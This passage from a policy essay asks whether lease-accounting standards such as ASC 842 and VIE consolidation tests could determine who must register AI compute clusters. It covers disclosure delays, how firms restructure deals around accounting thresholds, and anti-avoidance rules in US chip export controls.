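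Consolidation criteria could help define terms that regulators have left vague. The January 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to identify any individual who had "substantial control" over a customer or owned at least 25% of it, and the bureau asked the public how to define substantial control. Under the 2026 rule, a chip seller is expected to know whether a data center's customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" from a restricted country. Holland & Knight thinks this may require sellers to consider control as well as shareholdings.

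Suppose an investment fund in Singapore owns all the shares of a company that rents chips in Malaysia. A Chinese firm owns none, but it guarantees the company's debts and can replace the manager at any time without giving a reason. A search for shareholders would miss the Chinese firm. An accountant applying the VIE test would probably conclude that the firm had both power over the company and a significant financial stake in it. The bureau could tell sellers to look for guarantees and removal rights without making anyone rely on the Chinese firm's published accounts.

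Using disclosures only as leads has the smallest legal effect and the fewest ways to go wrong. Financial analysts already do something similar, as when Cape Fear Advisors identified Broadcom's unnamed customer. A regulator with the power to demand the contract could have confirmed the name in a day. But leads don't define a company's duties, so this approach can only support a rule that has its own test.

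### Auditors and penalties

The accounting tests have been used far more than any definition in the compute rules. They come with worked examples, guides of many hundreds of pages and official answers to awkward cases such as the bus batteries. There was no comparable guidance for "possess a cluster". Using the accounting tests, a lab's lawyer could already make a good guess at whether a contract gives the lab control over the use of particular chips, and could explain the answer to a court.

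An outside auditor has also checked the accounts. Auditors can see contracts that the public can't, and they have reason to examine large ones closely, as EY did with Meta's Hyperion venture. Under US law, a chief executive who willfully certifies a financial report knowing that it breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison. An agency setting up a new register of clusters would be unlikely to get penalties that severe.

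Criminal penalties apply to false accounts, but most of the difficult classifications are matters of opinion. A lab that reasonably decides its operator's right to substitute machines is substantive has not lied, even if some auditors would disagree, so the threat of prison does little to discourage a company from choosing the more convenient of two acceptable answers.

Companies have usually preferred to keep leases off their balance sheets, and a lab that wanted to avoid a compute rule would have the same preference. If investors instead rewarded companies for reporting more leased chips, the two incentives would conflict, and a regulator could give a company's accounts more weight. As things are, a regulator has more reason to check a contract reported as a service than one reported as a lease.

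### What a regulator would miss

Many of the relevant companies don't publish accounts. Anthropic disclosed its contracts only when it wanted to sell shares, and a lab that stays private may never do so. Financing vehicles rarely publish anything, and foreign labs may follow other standards. An agency could demand audited accounts from private labs, but an agency with that power could instead ask for a list of their clusters.

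Accountants also leave out or combine items too small to affect an investor's decision. At the example's price of $40,000 a chip, the 334 chips that together exceed the 2026 threshold cost about $13 million. Microsoft's leases that have not yet begun come to about $365 billion, some 27,000 times as much. No auditor would object if Microsoft's accounts didn't mention a $13 million cluster.

Even large clusters can't be identified from a company's lease totals. A $1 billion increase in lease assets could mean 25,000 new chips at the example's price, or an empty building of roughly 70 to 125 megawatts at the prices Kohli and colleagues give. Lease notes generally list dollar amounts and dates, but not the machines or their users.

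The delay is an even bigger problem for anyone concerned with training runs, because a run could end months before the public learns of the lease. Suppose a listed lab gets access to 50,000 B200 chips on January 2, 2027. The lease would first appear on its balance sheet for March 31, and large US companies have 40 days to file their quarterly reports, so the public might not learn of it until May 10. If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed, the lab could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 13 days, by the middle of January.

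The notes on leases that have not yet begun partly make up for this delay. A regulator could use them to see how much capacity a company is planning, though not when it starts a particular job.

Lease standards exist to inform investors, and the FASB can change them for that purpose at any time. Its research project on data centers could lead to new rules on guarantees or short leases. If a compute rule referred to ASC 842 without specifying a version, those changes would alter who had to register a cluster, even though no AI policymaker had chosen that result. A regulator could tie the rule to the version in force on a certain date, but companies would then have to classify their leases under both that version and the current one.

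### How companies reshape deals around accounting lines

Companies have repeatedly paid to get the accounting treatment they preferred. Examples include the lease structuring that SEC staff described under the old 90% threshold and the banks' response to FIN 46 in 2003. Many banks sponsored conduits, vehicles that bought loans and other debts with money raised by selling short-term debt to investors. Under FIN 46's expected-losses test, the sponsoring bank often had to consolidate the conduit.

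Daniel Bens and Steven Monahan found in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes* (2008) that the volume of such paper began to fall when the rule arrived, as US banks reduced their involvement. Banks also undertook costly restructurings to avoid consolidating their existing conduits. A common method was to sell an outside investor a note that absorbed most of the expected losses. The investor then became the primary beneficiary, while the bank continued to run the conduit.

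The example cluster shows that a company might have to give up little to avoid consolidation. Under the old rule, the lab's guarantee covered all $100 million of the vehicle's expected losses, which came from a one-in-three chance of a $300 million shortfall. Suppose an investor agreed to cover the first $160 million of any shortfall for a fee. The investor would then bear about $53 million of the expected losses and the lab about $47 million, so the lab would no longer consolidate the vehicle. The lab would still choose the hardware, use all the chips and pay almost half of the $300 million shortfall if it occurred.

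Some deals were designed so that two sets of rules would classify the same company differently. In a synthetic lease, a company was the owner of a building for tax purposes, so it could deduct depreciation, but only a tenant for accounting purposes, so the debt stayed off its balance sheet. Sarah Zechman used these leases in *The Relation Between Voluntary Disclosure and Financial Reporting* (2010) to examine what companies disclose about financing they keep off their balance sheets. Compute regulators can expect lawyers to design similar deals if one set of rules can treat a company as an owner while another treats it as a tenant.

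ASC 842 removed most of the reward for keeping the present value of lease payments below 90% of an asset's fair value, but it left other thresholds that companies can structure deals around. Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion and El Paso keep its lease liabilities small, but they also let it leave if demand is lower than expected. Because a deal can serve both purposes, it is hard to prove that any particular one was structured for its accounting, and a regulator that had to prove this would often lose.

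Export controls on chips suggest that companies will switch from having machines to buying a service if only the machines are regulated. In a January 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could therefore need a license to ship a chip to China, but apparently not to rent out time on the same chip in Malaysia. After the bureau tightened controls on chips, Chinese demand moved to rented capacity, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. Smuggling may account for part of those imports. Lease accounting draws its most important line in almost the same place, between leasing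 an asset and buying a service.

A compute rule tied to the line between a lease and a service would give companies a second reason to avoid leases. At present, a lab that turns a lease into a service reports less debt but has to accept that the operator may move it to other machines. If the change also spared the lab an expensive security program, the lab might accept the operator's terms more readily. Investors would also be worse off, because more obligations would leave the balance sheet for reasons unrelated to the business.

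### Anti-avoidance rules and duties on both parties

Regulators don't have to accept a contract at face value. They can forbid arrangements whose purpose is to avoid a rule, and US officials have written several such provisions. The January 2024 proposal defined a "transaction" to include any arrangement designed to evade its restrictions on malicious users. The 2026 rule adds up the computing power in linked data centers, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting one customer's work between two connected sites. According to National Law Review, the bureau also requires checks on customers' ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

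These provisions would catch the crudest schemes. If a lab divided a five-year contract into a chain of 90-day contracts with the same supplier for the same racks, a regulator could reasonably treat them as one contract. A real notice clause is harder to treat as avoidance because it changes the deal itself. The supplier risks an empty data hall, and the lab risks losing its machines. An anti-avoidance rule that ignored such changes would penalize companies for ordinary bargaining.

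Regulators can also reduce the incentive to relabel a contract by giving duties to both parties. If the supplier and the user each had to report a shared cluster, it would matter much less which of them an accountant thought was in control. The regulator could also check the two reports against each other. The user knows what the machines are for, and the supplier knows where they are and how much electricity they draw. Both reports would need to use the same identifying number for the cluster so that the regulator doesn't count the same chips twice.

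The 2026 rule partly does this. A chip seller has to find out what checks a foreign data center makes on its customers. According to Holland & Knight, if the data center can't or won't provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies a data center abroad. Relabeling one contract therefore won't protect all of these companies.

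Imposing duties on both parties creates its own problems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that operators may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts to buy capacity may not entitle them to ask. A financing vehicle with no staff can't monitor a lab's users, even if a rule requires it to. Duties for both parties work best when each has to report only what it already knows or can easily learn.

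The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026, contained a more precise method. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the bureau redesigned its approval program for data centers because different parties may own the building, own the chips, guard the site, secure the software and have access to the computing power. Under a rule organized by those roles, regulators could ask the owner about sales, the site's guards about entry and the user about training runs. They could then use lease criteria for a narrower question, such as whether a customer has particular machines or only a promise of capacity, and a mistake there would no longer determine who was responsible for everything else.
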